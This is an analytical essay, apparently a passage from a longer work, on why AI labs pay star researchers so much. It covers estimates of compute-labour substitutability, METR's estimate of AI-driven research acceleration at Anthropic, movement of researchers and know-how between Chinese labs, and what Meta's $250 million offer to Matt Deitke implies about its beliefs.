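The elasticity matters when labour grows many times over. With a hundred times the labour and the same chips, a lab does 30 times as much research if σ is 2, but less than twice as much if σ is 0.5. A lab can't hire a hundred times as many good researchers, but it might be able to run that many copies of an AI system that does their job.

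### Why the estimates disagree

Because of that possibility, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They wanted to know whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could set off explosive progress without extra chips. In their model, how fast algorithms improve depends on research effort F and on whether new ideas get harder to find. If σ is below 1, a fixed stock of chips limits F however many AI researchers a lab runs. Explosive progress would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve, which Whitfill and Wu thought fairly implausible.

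They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, one per company per year. They assumed that each lab picks the cheapest mix of people and compute for the research it wants to do. A lab should then use more compute per employee as computing gets cheaper relative to wages, and the increase should be larger the more easily compute can replace people. They estimated σ by regressing the logarithm of compute per employee on the logarithm of the ratio of wages to the price of compute.

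The estimated elasticity of substitution between people and compute was 2.58, which would make them strong substitutes. But a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as models get larger, because a trick that works on a small model may fail on a big one. So Whitfill and Wu also estimated a version in which the lab combines people with near-frontier experiments, whose number depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute. That version gave −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity near zero would make people and experiments almost perfect complements.

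The two versions disagree because one uses the price of a unit of computation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. Labs spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on wages. The price of a unit of computation was falling relative to wages, so by that measure labs appear to have replaced people with cheaper compute. But the price of a near-frontier experiment was rising faster than wages, because frontier models were growing so quickly. Labs still spent a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't do without them.

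Neither number is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. This especially weakens the version with experiments, because the assumption determines how many experiments a lab can run, which is one of the two inputs whose effect they were trying to measure. They acknowledged that this could make the result badly wrong. Their headcounts also include product and operations staff.

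The higher estimate is also shaky. It falls to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu described these checks as qualitatively similar to their main result, but a value below 1 means complements rather than substitutes. At least some research does seem to need experiments at close to full scale, so the true value may well be below 1, though the data can't settle the question.

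The model also treats all labour as alike, which leaves out the main reason for paying someone like Shazeer. A good architectural idea makes every chip in the lab more productive, so its value grows with the lab's compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrated this with mixture-of-experts, one of Shazeer's specialities. Using invented numbers, he supposed that the design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient in a run of 10^25.

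### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of algorithmic progress put a rough upper limit on how much all these ideas contribute together. In Davidson's example of how to calculate the gain, a lab trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. If matching the 2026 model with 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 operations, the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. But some methods help more in larger runs. The lab might find that its 2026 methods are only 2.5 times as efficient at the 2025 scale, and that the rest of the apparent gain came from having more compute to use them on.

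Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, two months of progress is equivalent to about 35% more training compute. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on training, a researcher whose ideas kept it two months ahead of where it would otherwise be would save it up to $3.5 billion a year. Google's $2.7 billion would then look reasonable. Nobody has shown that one person makes that much difference, and the saving would shrink as rivals learned the same ideas, but the calculation explains why a sensible company might take the risk.

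Anthropic has since given algorithms even more of the credit. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's pretraining loss curve, which tracks how well its models predict text before any later training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) noted that this figure includes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate the compute behind the company's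 models, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

This seems to favour people over chips, but labs also use compute outside a finished model's training run. Researchers run many experiments to find methods that reduce the compute needed for that final run. Kaplan still called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So rapid algorithmic progress could equally come from a handful of people having the crucial ideas or from a large staff trying thousands of small changes and keeping the ones that work.

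### When AI does the research

AI systems now do part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. A lab that can reproduce published work with AI has less need to hire researchers for what they have already published.

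The most detailed evidence on how much AI speeds up a frontier lab comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in training compute did not account for the change. They tentatively estimated that AI assistance caused about 80% of the acceleration.

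The uncertainty is large. The pace was between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

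Taken at face value, METR's central estimate implies that AI assistance raised the pace by about 80%. In the worked example, a lab with fixed compute would need 2.8 times as much research labour to produce 80% more research if σ is 2, and nine times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ were zero, no amount of labour would be enough. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Whitfill and Wu, though benchmark improvement isn't the same as research effort, and AI may also have helped Anthropic get more out of its chips.

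Whether this makes top researchers more or less important depends on which tasks AI takes over. Kwa, a researcher at METR, pointed out that the gains from faster coding are limited if the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time coding and AI reduces that time to zero, they can get at most twice as much done. They then spend all their time choosing what to try and interpreting the results. Two labs with the same AI system would differ mainly in how well their researchers did this, and a researcher with unusually good judgement could direct far more experiments than before.

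*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) sets out a formal model with the same logic. When AI becomes more efficient, it does more research per unit of compute, but only on tasks it can already handle. Because the tasks are complements, those left to people increasingly limit the pace of research, and the people who do them well become more valuable. As AI becomes more capable, it takes over more of these tasks, though limited compute for experiments could still slow research, as *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes.

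Automation has probably made the best researchers matter more, because AI has taken over coding faster than deciding what to work on. Ordinary engineers have become less important. The best researchers will keep this advantage only until AI systems can choose research directions as well as Shazeer can. After that, a lab's position would depend mostly on how good its best model is and how many chips it has to run it.

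That may happen soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no bottleneck that would obviously stop the acceleration. He also quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, according to which Claude would be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. A researcher who signed a four-year contract in June 2026 would then have three years left on it.

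## How know-how spreads when researchers move between Chinese labs

Noam Shazeer's best-known ideas were already public, but Chinese labs compete mainly for unpublished methods. Researchers change employers often enough at these labs that their moves give some idea of how those methods spread.

### The Chinese market

Baidu's lab was the first to lose researchers on a large scale. Baidu released Ernie Bot, China's first major answer to ChatGPT, in March 2023, and rivals immediately tried to hire the people who had built it. 徐 (2026) reported in *AI人才3次大迁徙* that one recruiter remembered companies bidding 2 million, 3 million and then 5 million yuan for the same person because "Ernie" was on their CV. The recruiter estimated that other companies eventually took 70% to 80% of Baidu's pretraining specialists. In 2025 two start-ups, Baichuan and 01.AI, pulled back from building large general-purpose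 models, and many of their researchers left too. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Tencent, the owner of WeChat, hired the most.

ByteDance then became the main target. Its Seed team, which develops the Doubao models, lost about 70 technical staff in a year, and nearly 30 of them went to Tencent, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance's Seed team loses 70 staff*. Tencent was preparing a new version of its Hunyuan model at the time. TechNode's *Tencent hires multiple core engineers from ByteDance's Seed AI team* (2026) reported that it hired specialists in training infrastructure, reinforcement learning and visual AI. ByteDance's losses look especially large partly because it employs so many AI researchers.

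The start-ups compete for the same people. Zhipu reportedly recruited in bulk from Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, and DeepSeek announced in June 2026 that it would at least double every department, according to 钟. One recruiter said DeepSeek and Moonshot AI keep staff better than the big companies do, according to ChinaTechNews.

华尔街见闻 gave the following annual pay for each level of the market. The dollar figures are approximate.

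| Group | Yuan | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| A few people in each lab's model team | over 100 million | over $14 million |
| 10 to 20 people at each large company | over 10 million | over $1.4 million |
| The most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more | $700,000 or more |
| Ordinary AI researchers | 2 to 3 million | $280,000 to $420,000 |
| Doctoral interns in core areas | 5,000 to 6,000 a day | $700 to $830 a day |

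The top of this scale is far below the $100 million packages Meta offered a few people, but pay has risen quickly. In late 2025 one large company began offering core staff at leading model start-ups three times their salary, and a start-up responded by raising its core staff's pay to about 10 million yuan. Many of these figures come from recruiters, who benefit when employers believe pay is high.

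A recruiter told the Chinese technology news outlet 36Kr (in an article republished by 华尔街见闻) that only about 200 people in China can lead large-scale pretraining. The number is a guess, but a small number makes sense because people learn the job by running training on thousands of chips, which only a few labs have, and each lab puts only a few people in charge. But demand for these specialists may have peaked. The recruiter who estimated Baidu's losses said that pretraining vacancies had fallen 30% to 40% from their high, while labs competed harder for people who work on reasoning and agents.

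### What a recipe contains

Besides the data mix and the order of the training stages, a recipe covers the size of the model, the settings for each stage and a record of what has failed. Labs publish some of this. *Seedance 1.0* (Gao, Guo, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), ByteDance's report on a video generator, explains that the model compresses video by a factor of 4 in time and 16 in height and width, makes a low-resolution version first and then sharpens it. It also says that ByteDance removed some examples of common kinds of video and added more of the rare ones, but not in what proportions, which a reader would have to find by experiment. ByteDance later became more secretive, and *Seedance 2.0* (Team Seedance, 2026) consists almost entirely of test results.

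Secrecy is only one reason recipes stay unwritten. Papers mostly describe what worked, so they leave out months of failed attempts. Some knowledge is also tacit, meaning people can use it more easily than they can explain it. For example, an experienced researcher may recognise that a sudden rise in a model's error will pass, while a newcomer would stop the run. 华尔街见闻 compared this to the early semiconductor industry, where engineers struggled to put everything they knew about manufacturing into patents.

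Knowing which methods fail can be worth more to a lab than a researcher's salary. A complete experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or more than 100 million. Suppose a lab has five promising methods, only one of which works, and each test costs 50 million yuan. Testing them in random order takes three tests on average. A new hire who already knows which one works saves the lab an average of two tests, or 100 million yuan.

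A job interview can pass on part of the same knowledge. If a candidate mentions that their team tried one of the other four methods and gave up, the average falls from 3 tests to 2.5, which saves 25 million yuan. One recruiter said a rival needs to offer about 20 million yuan a year to attract a senior DeepSeek researcher, so in this example the interview saves the lab more than a year of that pay, even if it never makes an offer. Real labs save money by testing ideas on small models first, but the comparison helps explain why 华尔街见闻 called interviews the most frequent source of leaks. Nobody seems to have measured how much candidates reveal.

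Keeping a recipe secret is hard even for a lab with low turnover. If ten people know the whole recipe and each has a 10% chance of joining a rival in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. If each person's chance is only 2%, the figure is still 18%. These calculations assume people decide independently. When a group leaves together, leaks are less frequent, but the rival gets more of the recipe at once.

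### Zhou Chang's move to ByteDance

Zhou Chang's move from Alibaba to ByteDance is often cited as a hire that transferred know-how. Zhou had led Alibaba's work on multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. TechNode's *ByteDance recruits Alibaba's large model leader amid dispute* (2024) reported that Zhou had joined ByteDance by October 2024, for at least 10 million yuan a year, and that more than ten colleagues went too. Alibaba reportedly started arbitration, alleging that Zhou had broken a noncompete agreement.

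According to 华尔街见闻, Zhou's arrival soon led to a breakthrough in ByteDance's multimodal work and laid the foundation for Seedance. The timing is consistent with this account, since Seedance 1.0 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' two video leaderboards in June 2025, about eight months after the move. In April 2026, Seedance 2.0 led both video rankings on Arena, a site where people choose between the outputs of two anonymous models.

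Other evidence makes Zhou's role in the first version doubtful. According to Tech Buzz China's *ZHOU Chang (周畅)* (2026), Zhou first ran a different part of Seed and took over video generation only after one of its leaders, Yang Jianchao, went on leave and another, Feng Jiashi, left. Neither Seedance report lists Zhou as a contributor. Reports sometimes leave out managers, but both of these list Wu Yonghui, the head of Seed.

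ByteDance had other people who could have built Seedance. Zeng Yan, who leads the model's development, joined the company straight from university in 2021, according to Cheng's *How Seedance put ByteDance back in the AI race*. Zeng was publishing research on video generation before Zhou arrived. Jiang Lu came from Google in February 2024 to lead video research, according to TMTPost's *Core Member of ByteDance's Seed LLM Team Quits for Meta* (2025). Jiang was a core contributor to Seedance 1.0, and the part of that model that compresses video follows MAGVIT, a method Jiang had helped develop at Google. But Google had published MAGVIT, so ByteDance could have used it without hiring Jiang.

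Alibaba's clearest contribution to Seedance 1.0 was its Qwen2.5 model, which ByteDance used to build the tool that rewrites users' prompts. Anyone can download Qwen2.5, so ByteDance didn't need to hire anyone for this either.

Zhou may well have improved Seedance 2.0 by setting priorities or securing chips, and the colleagues from Alibaba may have brought useful methods. Showing that the move caused the progress would require more specific evidence, such as an unpublished Alibaba method that ByteDance adopted soon after they arrived. The public evidence is a news report and suggestive timing, and the timing is less telling because Zhou didn't run the video team at first.

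### A closer race or a faster one

A researcher who brings a training method to a weaker lab can help it catch up, and can also advance the frontier if the two labs' methods work well together. Suppose lab A has a way of choosing data that makes training 1.5 times as efficient, and lab B has a way of adjusting the model during training that makes it 1.4 times as efficient. If B hires someone who knows A's method and the gains multiply, B's training becomes 2.1 times as efficient and B overtakes A. If both methods fix the same problem, B reaches only about 1.5 times, which closes the gap with A but doesn't advance the frontier.

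Cheng Ye'an's move from Zhipu to Moonshot seems to have combined the two labs' methods. Cheng was a core contributor to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 and joined Moonshot in 2026. According to 华尔街见闻, Cheng then worked mainly on training Moonshot's K3 to write software as an agent, which was one of Zhipu's strengths. Unlike Zhou, Cheng is on the new model's author list, so Cheng probably made a real contribution, although Moonshot's existing staff might have reached the same result a little later.

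Chinese labs now release models about every three and a half months, compared with every four and a half to six months earlier in the boom, according to 徐. Hiring probably contributed, but so did more chips and better coding tools. The best Chinese models still trail the best American ones. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index. So far, recipes spreading between Chinese labs have probably made the race closer without advancing the world frontier much. That would change if a Chinese lab took the lead, or if American labs adopted the combined methods.

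Some companies also recruit to hurt a rival. An employee of one large company told 36Kr that the company identifies a competitor's ten most important people and tries to hire them all. If they refuse, it encourages them to found start-ups and helps them find investors. Either outcome weakens the competitor, even when the company learns nothing.

### When a lab can't keep its methods

A lab has less reason to pay for developing a new method if rivals can get it by hiring the lab's researchers. Suppose the research costs 100 million yuan and the lab earns 20 million a month from the method while no rival has it. The research pays off only if rivals need more than five months to get the method. If departing staff cut that to three months, the lab loses 40 million yuan and would have done better to wait and copy another lab, but if every lab waits, the field slows down.

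Baidu moved early, but it lost its specialists and put less emphasis on the race for the best general model. This change of strategy probably caused departures at least as much as it resulted from them. Rivals began hiring from Baidu in 2023, but the heaviest losses came in 2024, after its chief executive said in October 2023 that companies should compete on applications. Recruiters also told 徐 that rigid management and weak share prices push researchers to leave, since shares make up more than half of senior technical pay at the big companies.

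The richest labs have kept investing and have tried to make departures less damaging. ByteDance raised its spending on bonuses by 35% and gave AI staff shares tied to its Doubao business. Seed also keeps two teams with similar abilities in its most important research areas, so that one can carry on if a rival hires the other. This doesn't protect ByteDance's secrets, though, because twice as many people know them.

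DeepSeek and Moonshot have published important methods themselves, so exclusive use can't be their only reason for doing research. Being first still brings them customers, recruits and prestige. Losing exclusive use probably discourages research more at companies with less money and fewer users. Only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain serious pretraining, although the cost of chips and competition from free models also explain why others gave up.

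### Travel limits and the effect of a US-only restraint

The Chinese government appears to be trying to stop know-how from leaving the country. *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (Bloomberg Law, May 2026) reported that people doing strategically important AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. The report relied on anonymous sources, and Reuters could not immediately verify it (Ghosh, 2026, *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek*). China had long applied similar rules to nuclear scientists and some academics.

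Regulations on foreign investment that took effect in July 2026 also restrict sending technical staff abroad in connection with prohibited exports, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*. These reported limits don't prevent a researcher from moving from ByteDance to Tencent. They may make it harder for Chinese labs to keep people who value their freedom to travel, as Semafor's *China's AI talent war heats up* pointed out.

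If American labs agreed not to recruit from one another, Chinese labs could still recruit from all of them. Wu Yonghui joined ByteDance after 17 years at Google, and Tencent put Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, in charge of its foundation models. Recruiters tell researchers at OpenAI that they could run a whole team in China instead of being one of several hundred. Chinese companies could make that pitch more easily if fewer American employers were bidding against them. Meta recruited Qiao Siyuan from Seed, but China's travel limits would make such hires harder for American labs.

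This probably wouldn't produce a large exodus. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the US in 2025, only one had gone the other way. More Chinese researchers are now returning home, according to *The returnees* (Liu, 2026), but many may have reasons unrelated to how American labs recruit.

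Chinese labs also depend less than they once did on people with American experience. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) reports on a study by the Hoover Institution and Stanford, which found that China now produces frontier researchers who have never studied, worked or published abroad. A restraint that covered only American labs would therefore do little to slow China's progress. It could still slow the spread of recipes between the leading American labs, but weaker American labs would find it harder to keep up with Chinese rivals who could still hire from one another.

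## What a $250 million offer to one researcher reveals about a lab's beliefs

Chinese labs pay heavily for people who know another lab's methods, but one of Meta's largest reported offers went to someone from a small start-up. In the summer of 2025, Mark Zuckerberg phoned Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had recently helped found a company called Vercept, and offered him about $125 million in stock and cash over four years. Deitke declined. Zuckerberg then met him in person, and Meta raised the offer to about $250 million, with up to $100 million of it in the first year. Deitke asked his peers for advice and accepted. This account comes from The New York Times' *A.I. Researchers Are Negotiating $250 Million Pay Packages. Just Like N.B.A. Stars* (2025), which relied on two people with knowledge of the talks. Meta declined to comment.

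A $250 million offer to one researcher can be taken to mean that the lab expects something extraordinary. Axios described the bidding as the most public sign of a race in which the AI giants are all betting on trillions of dollars in productivity gains. This reading usually combines two beliefs, though a company can hold either without the other. One is short timelines, the expectation that AI able to outdo human experts will arrive within a few years. The other is that the contest is winner-take-all, so whoever gets there first will keep most of the gains.

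### From an offer to a belief

Bayes' rule gives the size of the inference. Start with the odds that Meta holds both beliefs, then multiply them by the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(offer, if Meta holds both beliefs) / P(offer, if it doesn't)

Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 25% chance that Meta holds both beliefs, or odds of 1 to 3. If a company with those beliefs is ten times as likely to make the offer as one without them, the odds become 10 to 3, or 77%. If it is only twice as likely, they become 2 to 3, or 40%. The result depends on how often a company without the beliefs would pay this much, which we can't infer from the size of the offer alone.

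News coverage also weakens the inference, because reporters look for the biggest offer. Suppose a lab tries to recruit 50 people, and each has a 5% chance of getting a $250 million offer if the lab holds both beliefs and a 2% chance if it doesn't. An offer of that size to any particular person is then 2.5 times as likely if the lab holds both beliefs. But the chance that at least one of the 50 gets such an offer is 92% if it does and 64% if it doesn't, a ratio of about 1.5. Hearing about one huge offer should therefore raise the probability that the lab holds both beliefs from 25% to only about 33%.

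This correction matters less if huge offers were common. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, called $200 million over four years typical for Meta's new team. The New York Times' sources said initial offers were in the mid-tens of millions, which would make Deitke's final package an outlier.

### What the offer has to earn back

Spread evenly, the package costs $62.5 million a year. That is 0.087% of the $72.22 billion in capital expenditures that Meta (2026) reported for 2025 in its annual results. If Deitke's work let Meta get 0.087% more out of the equipment it was buying, it would cover the cost of his package, whatever anyone at Meta believed about superintelligence. The field makes that much progress in about four hours at the sixfold yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency mentioned earlier.

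That calculation is too generous to Meta, because much of the equipment runs its advertising and social networks. If only a tenth of the spending supported frontier models, Deitke would have to improve efficiency by 0.87%, or by about 1.4% to cover a first year at $100 million. One person on a small team could plausibly do that if the team's methods were used on every chip. Nobody has shown that Deitke did, but the offer made sense if Meta thought it likely enough that he would.

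Zuckerberg gave much the same reason in July 2025, when he told The Information that pay for the best researchers "is actually still quite small compared to the overall investment" in data centres. Siegler quoted him saying that a company spending hundreds of billions of dollars on compute should "compete super hard" for the 50 or 70 top researchers it needs. Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, said in *Why Meta Is Paying AI Engineers $100M* that a typical software start-up might spend 70% to 80% of its money on salaries, while a company training large models spends most of its money on hardware and can afford to pay its few researchers exceptionally well.

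Two Meta employees told the Times that the offers would be worth it if the new hires raised revenue by even half a percent. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $200.97 billion, so half a percent is about $1 billion a year. At that year's operating margin of 41%, the extra profit would be roughly $416 million, enough to cover one year of six or seven packages like Deitke's.

These calculations take the spending on data centres for granted. Saving a small fraction of a $72 billion bill is worthwhile only if the bill itself is worth paying, and perhaps Meta pays it because it expects superintelligence soon and thinks the winner will take everything. The question then is why Meta spends so much on chips, rather than why it offered Deitke so much. Someone who has already raised their estimate because of the data centres shouldn't raise it by the full amount again because of the salaries, since the same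 decision explains both.

Meta has more ordinary reasons to buy chips, too. Ng pointed out that AI-generated content could replace the users' posts that Meta sells advertising against. Zuckerberg also wants to avoid depending on other companies' technology. When Apple began letting iPhone users block tracking in 2021, Meta estimated that the change would cost it about $10 billion in the following year (Wallace, 2026, *Zuckerberg spent years building on Apple's terms*). That sum would pay 160 people for a year on Deitke's terms. A company facing such a loss might spend heavily on its own models even if it expected AI to improve slowly for decades.

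### Other reasons to pay this much

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why enormous pay for a few people is normal in some markets. Several mediocre singers don't add up to one great one, and a recording lets the great one serve the whole market at little extra cost. Small differences in ability therefore become large differences in income. A training method is like a recording because a lab can use it on every chip it owns. If one researcher would save a lab 1% of a $10 billion annual compute bill and another 1.1%, the lab should be willing to pay the better one up to $10 million more a year.

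The field's history supports Rosen's explanation. Three Toronto academics auctioned themselves to Google for $44 million in 2012, and Microsoft's head of research compared the cost of a top deep learning expert to that of a leading quarterback prospect in 2014, when few companies expected superintelligence within a few years. Basketball player Stephen Curry's latest four-year contract was worth about $215 million, and his team could justify it without expecting to win every future championship.

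Sanders and Schneier (2026) argued in *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* that companies are paying for a myth of lone genius. They cited studies finding that larger collaborations produce papers with more impact. These studies are good evidence that research needs teams, but they don't measure how much a team loses without its best member. A famous recruit may also help assemble the team. A former recruiter for Google DeepMind told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that a big name attracts other talent, though she warned against collecting a "trophy case of researchers".

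Highly valued shares make it easier for a company to offer large pay packages. Meta was approaching a market value of $2 trillion in July 2025, and $250 million is about 0.0125% of that. Paying in shares leaves existing shareholders owning slightly less of the company, but the loss to each of them is too small to notice.

Meta might also have wanted to keep researchers away from its rivals, or to make rivals pay more to keep them. SemiAnalysis thought Zuckerberg was "crushing the competitors" by raising their cost per employee. These motives explain the offers to OpenAI's staff better than the offer to Deitke. According to Benzinga's *'Zuck Reached Out And We Chatted'*, Deitke had worked at the Allen Institute for AI before co-founding Vercept in 2024, so hiring him took nobody from a frontier lab and probably brought Meta few secrets from competitors.

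To fear missing out, a lab only needs to believe that AI will be important. The Core Memory podcast episode *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* introduced the hiring of Alexandr Wang by saying that Zuckerberg could feel Meta fading in the race. He had felt something similar about mobile phones. Axios recalled that by 2012 he realised Facebook was behind on them, redirected the whole company, and later bought Instagram and WhatsApp. Smartphones mattered enormously to Facebook, but no single company ended up with all the profits from them.

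Finally, Meta may have paid too much. Suppose a researcher is worth $150 million and five labs make independent estimates, each equally likely to fall anywhere from $50 million to $250 million. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the five will average about $217 million. The lab with the highest estimate therefore tends to win and overpay unless bidders allow for this effect, which economists call the winner's curse. No other labs were reported to be bidding for Deitke, so the curse may not apply to him, but it probably inflated some of the other offers.

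### Pay in a winner-take-all contest

A lab in a winner-take-all contest values a hire by how much they improve its chance of coming first. Economists often model this with a formula associated with Gordon Tullock. If two labs have strengths x and y, the lab with strength x wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The number r measures how decisive a lead is. When r is 1, a lab twice as strong as its rival wins two times in three, and the same formula also describes a market that the labs share in proportion to their strength. When r is 4, a lab twice as strong wins 94% of the time. The table shows roughly how much a lab gains by becoming 1% stronger when the prize is $100 billion.

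| Hiring lab's position | Value of the hire if r = 1 | Value of the hire if r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| As strong as its rival | $250 million | $1 billion |
| Half as strong as its rival | $220 million | $220 million |

Between equal labs, pay rises steeply as the contest becomes more decisive, even though the researcher's work hasn't changed. If the hire comes from the rival and leaves it 1% weaker, the hire's value roughly doubles again. The rival has the same incentive to bid, so much of the two labs' spending cancels out. If r is 1 and the labs can buy strength at a constant price, each spends $25 billion, for a combined total of half the prize, and neither gets ahead.

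But Meta was well behind in mid-2025. In the bottom row, a small improvement is worth about the same in both kinds of contest, because a lab that far behind will probably lose a decisive contest with or without the extra 1%. One offer from a trailing lab is therefore very weak evidence about whether it thinks the winner takes everything.

The scale of Meta's campaign to hire a whole team could in principle be more informative than Deitke's package, because catching up with the rival would be worth about $17 billion if r is 1 and $44 billion if r is 4. But the campaign seems to have cost close to the lower figure, even including the $14.3 billion that Meta invested in Scale AI, and that investment also bought a stake in a working business. Meta could therefore have justified the campaign under either value of r.

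### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A company that expects AI to replace its researchers soon should prefer short contracts or pay most of the money early, because it would have little use for their work in the third and fourth years. Up to 40% of Deitke's package could arrive in the first year, compared with 25% under an even split, though Meta still committed around $150 million to later years. The large first-year share is consistent with Meta expecting to replace researchers soon, but it could also reflect good bargaining by Deitke or compensation for lost equity. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* noted that Meta's offers included compensation for equity that recruits gave up by leaving.

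The mix of cash and shares is also informative, because if Meta's leaders privately expected to win most of the gains from superintelligence, they would think its shares were cheap and prefer to pay in cash. Meta did offer some recruits large cash bonuses, but the reports don't divide Deitke's package into cash and stock. By October 2026 Meta was planning to sell a new class of non-voting shares to raise money while protecting Zuckerberg's control, according to The Straits Times' *Meta beats expectations but legal penalties hit profit amid AI race* (2026). Selling shares would be expensive if Meta's leaders expected the price to rise sharply soon, but the company needed the money. Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, reported that its free cash flow that quarter was minus $2.1 billion.

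The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Meta had frozen hiring in its AI division, only weeks after Deitke's deal became public. The October job cuts followed, and in 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, according to a news report that the user oce shared in an online forum. Yet Meta kept hiring stars. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) covered Luke Metz's arrival that August. The cuts don't count against a belief in short timelines, since a company in a hurry might well shed everyone who doesn't make it faster. They do fit superstar pay, since Meta was spending more on a few people and less on everyone else.

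Meta's long-lived investments are better evidence of what it believes, because they are much larger. It spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, and Deitke's four-year package equals about 16 hours of spending at that rate. Zuckerberg told the podcast host John Collison that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build and about $15 billion a year to run, and Meta has designed its Louisiana site to grow to five gigawatts. Wang said companies make such decisions "long before there's proof points". Meta evidently expects AI to be worth a great deal fairly soon, but building a data centre that takes years to complete would make little sense for a company that expected the race to end before it opened.

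Meta is also building a cloud business to sell AI computing power, which Bloomberg reported in July 2026 and Zuckerberg confirmed weeks later. This is probably the best evidence that Meta doesn't think a slight lead will decide everything, because a lab that thought so would want all its chips for its own research. Meta may only be selling capacity it can't use yet, but the plan still makes more sense for a company that expects to coexist with its competitors for a long time.

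Zuckerberg's public statements are consistent with this. In July 2025 he attributed Meta's investments to "conviction" about superintelligence, as Fortune (2025) reported. In his 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he wrote that people would be able to use superintelligence "in the next few years" and argued for distributing it widely. 华尔街见闻's *亚历山大王首次自曝：Muse Wonder搞砸了，Meta就会直接破产！*, an account of his interview with Collison, reported that he firmly believes AI will not be winner-take-all. So he professes short timelines but rejects the other belief. These statements are weak evidence of what he believes, because promising superintelligence soon helps with recruiting, and the head of a very large company has good reasons to deny that anyone will dominate.

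Susan Li's private warning to Wang about the consequences of failure is harder to dismiss as marketing, although Wang is the only source for it. Witman quoted him as saying that Li told him the new model had to be good, and that "if it's good, it's all good". She apparently didn't say that it had to come first. The evidence as a whole suggests that Meta expected very capable AI within years and wanted to be one of several companies selling it. Its spending on chips and its plans to sell compute support that conclusion much more than Deitke's pay does.

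### What the researcher believes

Deitke's acceptance is evidence about his own beliefs. He called Meta's project "the most exciting bet I've seen in tech history", according to Benzinga, though new recruits usually praise their employers. He may have expected superintelligence soon, or he may have thought $250 million was worth more than his share of Vercept. Meta had also told some candidates they would get 30,000 graphics processors for their research, which a small start-up could hardly match.

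Short timelines make some researchers want to earn money before AI takes over their work, but they can also make researchers stay at a lab they expect to win, because its shares could become far more valuable. SemiAnalysis reported that research and engineering leaders at OpenAI turned down offers of a billion dollars. Someone with $100 million in OpenAI shares would have to expect them to rise about tenfold to refuse for financial reasons alone. Some of the leaders may have expected that, and others may have cared more about their colleagues or OpenAI's mission.

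Researchers often turn down offers for reasons that have nothing to do with forecasts about AI. *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* describes a candidate who didn't want to give up a healthy working life for a few hundred thousand dollars more. Sanders and Schneier cited research showing that companies can hire scientists for about 20% less if they let them publish. A lab may have to pay extra because of a poor recent record or growing secrecy, reasons that have little to do with what its leaders expect from AI.

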